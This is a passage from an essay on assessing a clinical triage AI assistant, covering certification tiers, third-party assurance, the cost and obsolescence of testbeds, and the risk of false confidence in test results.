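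The tiers could also mislead. The proposal uses the LEED scheme for green buildings as its model, in which a building earns points in several areas and needn't do well in all of them. But under the weakest-link rule, good marks for privacy and transparency can't make up for missing evidence that patients understand the advice. A single grade also can't predict the results for every buyer, because the same assistant might overload the specialists in one group of clinics and not in another.

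A more modest certificate would be useful. It could confirm how often a named version of the assistant failed with a stated mix of patients, and whether the company reports incidents and announces changes. Each clinic group would then need to test only what depends on its own patients and staff. The certificate should lapse when the version changes.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a method that outside assessors could use. Assessors interview people ranging from managers to those the system affects, examine the system's data and results, and grade both the process and the outcome against a written standard. The team applied the method to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that assessors can use the method to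 find problems. The team did not test whether systems with a better process produce better outcomes.

### Cost, obsolescence and false confidence

Testbeds like these take a lot of time. Calling 800 patients for 15 minutes each takes 200 hours. Testing 80 clinicians three times on 50 cases, at three minutes per case, takes another 600 hours of clinician time. A group of twelve clinics might manage that, but a single practice probably couldn't and would have to rely on shared testbeds or other people's results.

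Much of the cost is avoidable when the stakes are low. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, notes that setting credibility requirements first limits how much simulation, physical testing and documentation a project needs. An assistant that only reminds patients of appointments needs none of the three testbeds. Even for triage, a short calculation was enough to show that a one-clinic trial couldn't answer the question about specialists. The objection is much harder to answer for very rare failures, because no affordable testbed is large enough. For those failures, the clinics have to rely on safeguards, such as a rule that sends anybody with chest pain straight to a person.

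Testbeds also go out of date at different speeds. If the supplier installs a new model, the clinics can reuse the queue simulation and update only the expected rise in referrals, but they have to review a new sample of conversations and, if the advice reads differently, repeat part of the patient trial. This costs less than the first round because the method and staff are already in place.

The skill study has no such remedy, because it takes a year and the supplier may replace the model several times before it ends. The clinics could freeze the version, but they would then be using an inferior assistant for the sake of the study. Or they could accept the updates, and the findings would describe an assistant that changed during the year. Clinicians might rely more on a more accurate model and lose skill faster, so a reassuring result from the first year would be weak evidence about the second.

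False confidence is the most serious of the three objections, because people can conclude more from a detailed testbed than its results support. A manager who has watched real doctors use the assistant in a realistic clinic may forget that no patient in the test needed a translator. Written assumptions help only if decision-makers read them, and even careful wording cannot stop someone from treating evidence that supports a claim as proof of it.

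Published forecasts protect better than careful wording. If the testers say in advance how many referrals they expect and how far off they might be, anyone can later check whether they were right. After several forecasts, the managers will know how much to trust this testbed on this kind of question. They should also compare it with what they would otherwise have used, which may well be a benchmark score and the supplier's demonstration. If those predict the clinics' results equally well, the testbed isn't worth its cost.
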